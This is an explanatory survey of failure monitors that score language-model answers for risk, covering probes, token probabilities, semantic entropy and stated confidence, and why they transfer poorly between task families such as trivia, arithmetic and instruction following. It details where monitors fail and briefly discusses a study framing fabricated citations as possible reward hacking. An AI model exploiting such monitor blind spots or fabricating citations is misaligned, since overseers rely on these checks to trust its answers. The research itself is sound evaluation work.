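# Why monitors that work on one task family fail on another

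## What is a failure monitor, and what is a task family?

A failure monitor is a procedure that gives each answer from a language model a risk score. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Developers can use the score to hold an answer back, pass it to a person, or spend more computation on it. The monitor runs without an answer key, so it relies on indirect signs, such as how much probability the model gave to its own words, or whether it gives the same answer a second time. Researchers choose and tune these signs on questions whose answers they already have. As a result, a monitor that separates right answers from wrong ones well on trivia may do little better than chance on word problems.

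*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines the monitor's job. A model receives a question $q$ and writes a response $\hat{y}$. The label $z$ is 1 if the response is correct, judged against the known answer $y$, and 0 if it is wrong. The monitor has to predict $z$ without seeing $y$. The labels apply only to the model that wrote the responses, since another model would get other questions wrong. Orgad and colleagues drop every case in which the model declined to answer, because those are easy to spot, so the remaining failures are all wrong answers.

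A task family is a group of tasks that draw on the same kind of skill. Fact recall, mathematical reasoning and instruction following are three examples. Task families differ in subject matter and in how people decide that an answer has failed. The second difference causes many problems for monitors.

### One question from each family

A typical fact-recall question is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" The model replies with a phrase or a sentence, and a script or a second model compares the reply with the reference answer, Jack Higgins. The question comes from *TriviaQA*, in which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They meant it as a reading test and supplied documents that usually contain the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues,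 2024) left such documents out, so that models had to answer from memory, because models that could consult them made too few mistakes to study.

A correct reply may not match the reference word for word. Most TriviaQA answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for those the key also accepts any alias that Wikipedia lists. For short replies, Farquhar and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference (the F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus words) exceeds 0.5. For full sentences, they ask GPT-4 whether the reply means the same as the reference. Some labels are still wrong. When Joshi and colleagues read 100 replies from an early reading system that had been marked wrong, they found 3 valid answers missing from the key, 3 questions with a wrong reference answer, and 12 replies that were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".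 A monitor would be penalised for giving those replies a low risk score.

An example from mathematical reasoning is this problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps to solve: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, so how many does each person eat? The model writes out its steps (8 dozen, 96 cookies, 96 divided by 16) and ends with a number. A script checks only whether that number is 6. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, points out that a solution can reach the right number by flawed reasoning and still count as a success.

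The answer key can also be wrong, as it is for one of the three sample problems in the paper by Cobbe and colleagues. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, where three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 of the 36 cans, leaving 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 more, for a total of 25, and gives 11 as the answer, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors this serious. Such errors matter more for a strong model, because bad labels make up a larger share of its apparent failures.

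MATH is harder than GSM8K and contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and difficulty levels from 1 to 5. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is 7). *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) requires the final answer to be inside a box, so that a program can find it and check for an exact match. Before comparing answers, the program standardizes their format, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignoring units.

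Instruction following is quite different. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as writing a set number of paragraphs, avoiding a certain word or commas, or producing JSON. One prompt asks for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, along with the location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a 20-word reply that invents the builder is labelled a success.

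Even here, the label depends on the rule chosen. If a prompt asks the model to end with a set phrase and the model prints that phrase in bold, a plain text match marks it as a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one, where the loose score also tries the check after stripping bold marks, the first line or the last line. The loose score can miss real failures, since cutting the first line may bring an overlong reply under its limit. The failure rate also depends on whether instructions or prompts are counted. Under the strict rule, GPT-4 broke 16% of the individual instructions, and the same responses broke at least one instruction in 23% of the prompts.

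Grouping tasks into families by skill, rather than by dataset or topic, has some support from experiments on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between some datasets that need similar skills, such as sets of factual questions, but mostly did not transfer further. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found the same clustering, with general fact questions in one group and arithmetic in another. The borders are rough, however. Biology questions presumably also test fact recall, yet they stood apart from general trivia in the 2025 experiments. Nobody has shown that families are more than a useful working category.

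### What each kind of monitor reads

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. An output probability signal turns the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a risk score. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Long answers have lower totals simply because they are long, and researchers often divide by the number of tokens $N$:

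$$\text{risk}(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. Farquhar and colleagues note that this division has some empirical success but little theory behind it. Another version uses the least probable token instead of the average. The problem with both is that token probabilities reflect wording as well as content. If a model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", each sentence gets a lower probability even though both give the same answer.

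Self-consistency avoids this by comparing several answers to the same question. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The procedure samples a handful of answers, sorts them into clusters that share a meaning, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the clusters. Two answers go into the same cluster if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a separate language model judges that. With $c$ for a cluster, the formula is

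$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, into one cluster with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, a much better measure of how unsure the model is.

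Farquhar and colleagues add a discrete version for models whose probabilities are not available. It replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each cluster. If eight of ten attempts at Beth's cookies end in 6 and two end in 8, the discrete entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2)$, or about 0.50. The clustering can wrongly separate answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", which makes the model look uncertain when it is not. A more serious limit is that a model that makes the same mistake every time has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets arbitrary errors and does not help with systematic ones.

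Another monitor is stated confidence, the number or phrase (such as "fairly sure") that a model gives when asked how confident it is. A reply of 85% becomes a risk score of 0.15. P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), is a related method. The model is shown its own proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". P(True) is therefore a self-assessment measured by a token probability, which places it between stated confidence and monitors based on token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to judge their own samples plausible, and that it helps to show the model several of its other attempts before it judges one.

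A probe skips the output and looks inside. While the model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, the activations. In one of the models that Azizian and colleagues studied, Qwen 2.5 7B, the list has 3,584 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into a probability that the answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top h + b)}}$$

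The vector $h$ holds the activations, $\theta$ the weights and $b$ a constant. One minus this probability is the risk score. To find the weights, Azizian and colleagues collect $N$ answers that they already know to be correct or wrong. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the probe gives to the true label of answer $i$. The best $\theta$ and $b$ are those that make this quantity as small as possible, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between its two terms:

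$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows whenever the probe puts an answer on the wrong side. The second keeps the weights small, so that the probe does not fit chance patterns in the training set. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it runs quickly. The choice of token takes some care. Orgad and colleagues got much better results from the token that carries the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) than from the last token of the reply. On TriviaQA, with the model Mistral-7b-instruct, this change raised their probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

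The last kind of monitor reads the text as a person would. It can be a judge model, which is a language model prompted to say whether the answer is right, or a verifier, which is a model trained for the purpose. Zhou and colleagues warn that a judge is only as good as its own grasp of the task. GPT-4 is not a monitor in this sense when it grades trivia answers, because it sees the reference answer. To train a verifier, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, labelled each solution by its final number, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. They found that a small verifier did well on the solutions of a much larger model, and suspected that it often relied on coarse rules of thumb for telling one model's good solutions from its bad ones. There is no particular reason to expect such rules to work on trivia.

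Which of these a developer can use depends on their access to the model. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort close to a hundred methods by the access they need in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. Stated confidence and the discrete form of semantic entropy need only the model's replies, while methods that use output probabilities or activations need access to the model's internals. Outside researchers can read activations only in models with open weights, so most published evidence on probes concerns such models, and often small ones. Orgad and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Azizian and colleagues mostly did too. Probes and verifiers also need labelled failures from some task to train on.

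### How to score a monitor

Suppose a model gives five answers, two failures and three successes. The monitor assigns the failures risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the successes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a failure with a success. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than all but the success at 0.5. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, a fraction of 0.83.

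This number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means that the monitor ranks answers backwards, and papers differ in how they report this. When Orgad and colleagues test a probe on a different dataset, they report either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so their transfer figures are never below 0.5. A probe that ranks answers backwards can therefore look like one that ranks them correctly.

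AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To act on a score, a developer needs a threshold, the value at or above which the monitor flags an answer. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor in the example flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.5. It misses one of the two failures, a miss rate of 1/2, and flags one of the three successes, a false-alarm rate of 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches both failures without adding a false alarm. Raising it to 0.6 removes the false alarm but leaves the miss. Usually, though, lowering the threshold to reduce misses adds false alarms.

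A developer may also want to take the score at face value, so that of all answers with a risk near 0.3, about 30% really are failures. A monitor with this property is well calibrated. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the actual share of failures and the average score, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

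$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{failure share}(B_m) - \text{average risk}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Textbooks write it in terms of accuracy and confidence, which gives the same number. With one bin for values below 0.5 and one for 0.5 and above, the five answers have an error of 0.12. The choice of bins affects the result. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin.

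A monitor's calibration can get worse while its ranking stays the same. Halving every score in the example does not change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the calibration error rises to 0.18, and a threshold of 0.5 now flags nothing. A monitor that keeps its AUROC on a new task may therefore be useless there until someone resets the threshold.

### What can change between building and use

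A monitor reads $X$ and predicts $Y$, whether the answer is a failure. Statisticians call it dataset shift when the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ differs between the data used to build a predictor and the data it is later applied to. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions, which separate problems that need different remedies.

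The mildest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. For example, a monitor built on questions about films might be applied to questions about rivers, where a given signal still indicates the same risk. The monitor can nevertheless go wrong if the new signals fall outside the range of the data it was built on.

In prior probability shift, the failure rate, $P(Y)$, changes, but what failures and successes look like, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the same symptoms indicate the disease more often than before. Language models' failure rates vary widely. Under IFEval's strict rule, GPT-4 failed 23% of the prompts and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, failed 57%.

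A pure change of this kind doesn't affect the AUROC, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, because they depend on how the monitor scores failures and successes, not on how many of each there are. It does change the share of flags that are justified. Suppose a monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 answers. If half of them are failures, it raises 450 flags, of which 400 are justified. If only 50 are failures, it raises 135 flags, of which 40 are justified. The monitor's probabilities become miscalibrated for the same reason. If the new failure rate is known, they are easy to correct with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains.

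The relation between signal and failure can also change, which is called concept shift. The survey of medical imaging mentions certain hazy patches on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards, so the right label for the same image changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the signal means.

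On trivia, a failure monitor can treat a name that the model writes with high probability as a fairly good sign of a correct answer. On the ice-rink prompt, the model may write the name with equally high probability, but the label depends on a word count, so the name is irrelevant. Token probability can also mislead in a mathematical solution, where an improbable token may be just an unusual choice of verb, and the error that ruins the answer may be a digit the model wrote with high probability.

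Task-type shift, a change in the kind of task between building and use, usually brings all of these changes at once. When a probe built on TriviaQA is used on GSM8K, the inputs are different. Azizian and colleagues mapped the activations and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, and that the difference between right and wrong answers was minor by comparison. The failure rate will rarely be the same on both datasets. The relation between signal and failure is also likely to differ, because a wrong name and a wrong sum need not affect the activations in the same way. Testing the probe on more trivia questions would reveal none of this. Correcting for the new failure rate would not fix the probe either, because it adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking of the answers.

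## How much does a trained monitor lose on a new kind of task?

Probes often keep much of their accuracy on other datasets from the same task family. On a different family, they rarely beat the model's own token probabilities, which need no training. In one experiment, a probe did no better than probes fitted to random labels. Other studies have reported better transfer. Much of the disagreement comes from how different the tasks were and what each study counted as success.

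### Early results on true and false statements

The hope that one probe might work everywhere dates from 2023. Azaria and Mitchell collected true and false factual statements on several subjects for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and trained a classifier on a model's activations for these statements. Azizian and colleagues recount that a classifier trained on some subjects could accurately identify true statements on another. Marks and Tegmark studied similar statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Its title became a name for the idea that a single flat boundary in activation space separates true from false. Orgad and colleagues cite the paper as an argument for one universal encoding of truth.

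The evidence was mixed from early on. Marks and Tegmark's probes did worse on datasets outside their training data, although adding negated versions of the statements helped. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that trivial changes to the statements, such as adding negations, lowered the probes' accuracy by roughly 20%. A statement and its negation share nearly all their words, so a probe that fails on negations has probably learned something other than truth.

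These experiments also have limited bearing on task-type shift. The subject of the statements changed, but judging them still required factual knowledge. In addition, the model was reading finished statements, whereas a failure monitor has to judge answers the model writes itself.

### Ten datasets and four models

Orgad and colleagues set a harder test. They had four models (Mistral-7b and Llama 3 8b, each with and without instruction tuning) answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, and trained a separate probe for each dataset and model. Most datasets supplied 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing, but the arithmetic set, Math, supplied only about 2,000 and 650. Math is easier than the competition set MATH and unrelated to it. In one problem, John cycles 15 miles, Jill rides 5 miles less and Jim goes 20% as far as Jill, and the model has to give Jim's distance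 (2 miles).

The probes read activations at the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every layer and token and found a strong signal right after the question. The signal faded as the model wrote its response, then peaked again at the exact answer tokens. Probes on the middle and later layers worked best.

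Finding the exact answer takes an extra step. If a task has only a few possible answers, simple rules can find it. Otherwise a script searches the reply for the reference answer, and if that fails, Mistral-7b-instruct gets up to five attempts to copy out the short answer. Orgad and colleagues drop the questions where all of these methods fail. A monitor in real use has no reference answer, so a model would have to extract the answer every time. That seems feasible, at least on trivia. In a trial with 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models extracted the answer from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time.

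The table gives each probe's AUROC on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, using Mistral-7b-instruct. The last column is for the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which Orgad and colleagues treat as their strongest output probability signal. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Probe | Lowest logit |
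|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia from memory | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts from memory | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with context | Answer the same kind of question from Wikipedia text | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with context | Answer real search queries from Wikipedia text | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Math | Solve arithmetic word problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
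| Winobias | Decide which profession a pronoun refers to | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | Decide what a pronoun refers to, using common sense | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive | 0.97 | 0.87 |

On Math, the probe scores 0.92 and the logit signal 0.71. A related signal, the lowest token probability in the answer, scores 0.75. On the pronoun and inference tasks, the logit signal is close to chance, while the probe still scores between 0.84 and 0.93. The probe's lead is smaller on factual questions and can disappear. For Mistral-7b without instruction tuning, the lowest token probability scores 0.85 on TriviaQA and the probe 0.84.

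To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues took each dataset in turn as the target. They picked the layer and token position that worked best on the target, trained probes there on the other datasets, and tested those probes on the target. This slightly overstates how well probes transfer in practice, because choosing the layer and position this way requires labelled answers from the target, and a developer facing a new task would have to guess them.

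Probes score above 0.5 on most pairs of datasets, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the scores count backwards rankings as successes, so even a worthless probe will usually score a little above 0.5. Orgad and colleagues therefore also compared each probe with the logit signal, which needs no training, by subtracting the signal's AUROC on the same target. Few probes trained on another dataset scored higher than the logit signal. On Math, for instance, such a probe would have to score more than 0.71 to do so. They conclude that earlier evidence for transfer may have been overstated, because most of it could reflect information already available in the output.

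I would separate two claims here that the subtraction tends to run together.

If a probe trained on another task and the logit signal both have an AUROC of 0.71, a developer should use the logits. The two may still flag different answers. The probe could hold information that the logits lack, and comparing their AUROCs cannot show whether it does.

The logit baseline that a borrowed probe has to beat also varies a great deal between datasets. On Movies the baseline is 0.74, and even a probe trained on Movies reaches only 0.81. On Winogrande the baseline is 0.48, which is worse than random guessing. Orgad and colleagues found successful transfer within two groups: facts from memory (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and common sense (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). The factual result is more impressive because the logit signal is already strong there. In the common-sense group, a probe can beat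 the logits and still be of little use.

The other three models showed the same broad pattern, but they differed enough that Orgad and colleagues suspect each model encodes correctness in its own way. Transfer between TriviaQA and Math was better in one direction than the other, and they do not explain why.

### Facts and arithmetic on seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues ran a similar experiment but made different choices at nearly every step. Their models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes read the last token of the reply, or the one before it, instead of the exact answer, and a judge model labeled the replies with access to the reference answers. Of the seven datasets, two contain general fact questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two test reading comprehension on general topics (TriviaQA and SQuAD), one covers biology (BioASQ), and two cover arithmetic (GSM8K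 and the simpler SVAMP).

Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. Performance dropped substantially for most other combinations of training and test datasets, including those with biology or arithmetic. The pattern was similar for all three models, both token positions and both layers tested. Probes with similar weights tended to transfer better to each other's datasets.

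The two experiments are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Orgad and colleagues might have picked a token position that suits one task at a time, and Azizian and colleagues might have missed a shared signal by reading the end of the reply, but it is less likely that both choices produced the same failure by accident. Still, all seven models are small, and both studies use TriviaQA as a main factual dataset.

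Several studies that Azizian and colleagues survey are more favourable to transfer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their trained confidence estimates got worse on new tasks, but still judged the transfer decent. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a whole model to estimate its uncertainty and reported good results on a couple of unseen datasets, but did not test this systematically. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so these results do not show that a linear probe on fixed activations would transfer equally well.

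Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) had a narrower aim in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They trained probes to recognise unanswerable questions, then tested them on the same task with datasets outside the training data. The probes lost accuracy, but still beat probes that were trained on the test datasets and read the model's first layer. That is a weak baseline, because the first layer has done very little processing.

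How much the tasks differ explains much of the remaining conflict between findings. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that their probes transferred between similar reasoning datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed. Testing a mathematics probe only on more mathematics will therefore give an optimistic result, which is correct for mathematics but may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

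### Invented citations and other tests from 2026

Similar subject matter does not guarantee transfer, however. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried a truth probe of the early kind on references that a model had made up. The probe was trained on 4,026 true and false statements that Naboulsi built from the question sets TruthfulQA and SciQ. It reached an AUROC of 0.947 on further statements of the same kind, but 0.434 on 4,587 citations (2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real) from the same model's answers to questions about law, science and medicine.

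That is slightly worse than guessing, but the difference from 0.5 means little. Naboulsi refitted the probe twenty times with the true and false labels shuffled, so that there was nothing to learn. These refits scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the citations, and 30% of them were at least as far from 0.5 as the real probe. The probe would also have failed at any other layer, since none gave more than 0.528.

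A probe trained on citations did far better. Naboulsi fitted it to about half of the citations and tested it on others from different questions, where it scored 0.886. The activations therefore carried a usable signal that the truth probe had missed. A probe trained to predict a rough measure of question difficulty separated real from fabricated citations with an AUROC of only 0.522, which suggests that the citation probe did more than recognise hard questions, on which models fabricate more.

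Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered the analysis and specified that a failure would be interpreted as a failure of transfer, not as evidence that the model lacks a signal for fabrication. Naboulsi trained the probe on short claims that the model read and tested it on citations that the model wrote. Either the change from claims to citations or the change from reading to writing could have broken the probe. The result also comes from a single model, Tülu-3-8B, compressed to 4 bits to fit the available hardware. The registered plan called for a 70B model, which Naboulsi could not afford to run.

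*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss for a monitor that works quite differently. The monitor keeps a bank of the model's past tasks, recording the model's stated confidence and whether it succeeded on each. For a new task, it retrieves the 50 past cases most similar in content and stated confidence, and computes how often the model was right in them. It then shows the model these cases, asks it to restate its confidence, and averages the restated confidence with the success rate. The paper tests four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are far more capable than the models in the probe experiments.

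When the bank came from another task family, the AUROC fell by a median of 0.08. The families are reasoning, code, questions with images, and agent tasks, so this figure does not directly measure a move from facts to mathematics. The drop was largest for code, because the other banks contain no programming. A bank from the same family transferred with almost no loss. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a bank from a different coding collection scored between 0.720 and 0.734, compared with 0.726 for SWE-bench's own bank.

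If nothing in the bank resembles the new task, the method, unlike a probe, falls back towards the model's usual success rate at that level of stated confidence. It should then perform about as well as stated confidence alone, which is normally well above chance, but the bank may no longer be useful. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the full method averages 0.84 over the four models and stated confidence alone averages 0.81, so a loss of 0.08 would more than cancel the gain. On the programming set LiveCodeBench, the bank's advantage is larger, about 0.16, but borrowed banks also do worst on code.

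*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) comes closest to comparing the task families of interest, with three datasets each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Kale's monitor estimates the chance of success before the model starts to answer. Kale trains a probe on activations from after the answer, then trains a predictor to reproduce the probe's scores using activations from before the answer. On five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the predictor had a lower calibration error than an ordinary pre-answer probe, and it usually kept this advantage on an unseen dataset from the same domain. The advantage was clearest for factual recall and smallest for mathematics.

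Between domains, the advantage appeared only with some models and some amounts of training data, and Kale reports the experiment as a negative result. The experiment is weaker evidence of failure than the probe experiments because it measures transfer by calibration error rather than ranking. A different failure rate alone could raise that error, although Kale limited the problem by sampling the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total.

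None of these experiments tested instruction following. They measured losses on facts, arithmetic, common sense, code and a few other skills, so applying their results to a monitor trained on trivia and used on a prompt with a word limit would be a guess.

### When above chance is not enough

Many of the favourable results show only that the AUROC is significantly above 0.5, which is easy to achieve with a large test set. If a test contains 10,000 answers and half are failures, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.006, so even 0.52 is significant.

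The shuffled probes in Naboulsi's experiment suggest that this standard is far too lenient for transfer. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.625, even though the standard error with 4,587 citations is below 0.01. This is probably because real and invented citations differ in many ways, and an arbitrary direction in activation space will line up with some of those differences by chance. A larger test set would not remove this effect. Another shuffled probe scored 0.398, which would count as 0.602 under the scoring rule of Orgad and colleagues. A borrowed probe that scores 0.6 may therefore have learned nothing useful for the new task.

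Even a genuine AUROC of 0.60 is of little practical use. If the risk scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer wants to catch at least 80% of failures, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92, which the Math probe achieves on its own dataset, would wrongly flag about 13% of correct answers. At 0.71, the level of the logit signal, it would wrongly flag 52%, and at 0.60 it would wrongly flag 69%. Flagging answers at random would catch as many failures by wrongly flagging 80% of correct answers.

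Azizian and colleagues report error rates for probes trained on six of their datasets and tested on the seventh. At the default threshold, the probes missed 34% of failures on average and flagged 48% of correct answers. Flagging 48% of all answers at random would miss 52% of failures, so the probes did better than chance. But the miss rate varied widely between tasks, and in the worst fifth of cases the probes missed at least 69% of failures.

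## Do monitors that need no training hold up better across tasks?

Monitors that need no training hold up better across tasks in some ways but not others. They can't learn the quirks of a training set, and in the best case they rank answers as well on arithmetic as on trivia. But their scores depend heavily on how the prompt makes the model answer, and the same score rarely indicates the same risk on two tasks. The evidence covers facts, arithmetic, logic and code, but not instruction following.

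A monitor may rank answers less accurately on a new task, or it may rank them as well as before but score them on a different scale. A developer can correct the scale with a modest number of labelled answers from the new task, but can't fix a worse ranking that way.

### One small model on three kinds of question

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested untrained signals on one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Their datasets included BoolQ (yes/no questions), TriviaQA and GSM8K. They used about 1,000 questions per dataset for stated confidence and about 500 for the other signals. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

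| Signal | BoolQ | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence, five answers | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of five answers | not reported | 0.79 | not reported |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Probability combined with similarity | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, holds up across trivia and arithmetic, scoring 0.84 on both. It does much worse on BoolQ, where every answer is a single word, so differences in answer length can't explain the drop. The combined score is 0.01 higher on BoolQ, but with 500 questions that lead is too small to tell us much.

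Stated confidence on GSM8K is both poorly calibrated and of little use for ranking answers. The model's average confidence was 90% on BoolQ, where it got 78% right, and 68% on TriviaQA, where it got 50% right. On GSM8K, its average confidence was 98.8%, and it got 65% right. It was therefore overconfident by 12 points on BoolQ, 18 on TriviaQA and 34 on GSM8K. Because the GSM8K average is so close to 100%, nearly all answers have almost the same score, so the scores do little to rank them.

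Sampling five answers helps on GSM8K. Hobelsberger and colleagues add up the stated confidence of the answers that agree with the majority and divide by the total for all five. When every stated confidence is close to 99%, the result is about the same as the share of answers that agree, so the improvement comes almost entirely from self-consistency rather than the stated confidence.

The two scores of 0.84 also don't reflect the work of resetting the threshold for each task, which a developer would have to do because longer answers get lower probabilities. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer probability of 0.73, while 150 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.22. A rule that flags everything below 0.5 would pass the short answer and flag the long one, even though each token in the long one is more probable.

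Hobelsberger and colleagues therefore rescale the scores separately for each dataset, capping the most extreme 2% and stretching the rest to run from 0 to 1. This requires a batch of answers from the new task but no labels. They measured this signal's calibration error after rescaling (0.15 on TriviaQA and 0.10 on GSM8K), so their results do not show how large the error would be if a developer kept the TriviaQA scale for a new task.

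### When the model answers without working

In a much larger comparison, Ou and colleagues found worse results on arithmetic. They tested 16 signals on answers that the models gave without first writing out any reasoning. The table shows the AUROC of six of these signals for two small models.

| Signal | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
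| Probability of the whole answer | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average over tokens | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Deg (agreement between samples) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

None of the 16 signals reached 0.70 on GSM8K with either model. The best signal on trivia depended on the model. Output probabilities did better than agreement between samples for Qwen3-4B but worse for Llama 3.2 3B.

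Much of the loss on GSM8K probably comes from not letting the models write out their steps. Judging from the published accuracy curves, Qwen3-4B solved about 4% of the problems in this setting and Llama 3.2 3B about 7%. Llama 3.2 3B solved 69% in the experiment by Hobelsberger and colleagues, which allowed written steps. A signal that works on complete solutions may not work on answers guessed without them, even when the problems are the same.

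Results on trivia show a similar problem, and missing steps cannot be the reason there. The probability of the whole answer, computed for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, has an AUROC of 0.84 in one study and 0.60 in the other. This gap of 0.24 is as large as Qwen3-4B's drop between trivia and arithmetic. Differences in prompts, marking or the exact version of the model might explain it. Monitors that need no training clearly still involve choices that affect the result.

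Ou and colleagues take the low scores on GSM8K as a sign that uncertainty is harder to measure in mathematics. Two of the measures they cite, the area under the precision-recall curve and the average accuracy of the answers that a monitor accepts, fall automatically when a model gets few answers right, so they are poor evidence for this claim. The drop in AUROC is better evidence, but it is imprecise because there are few correct answers, and its standard error is about 0.04 for some signals.

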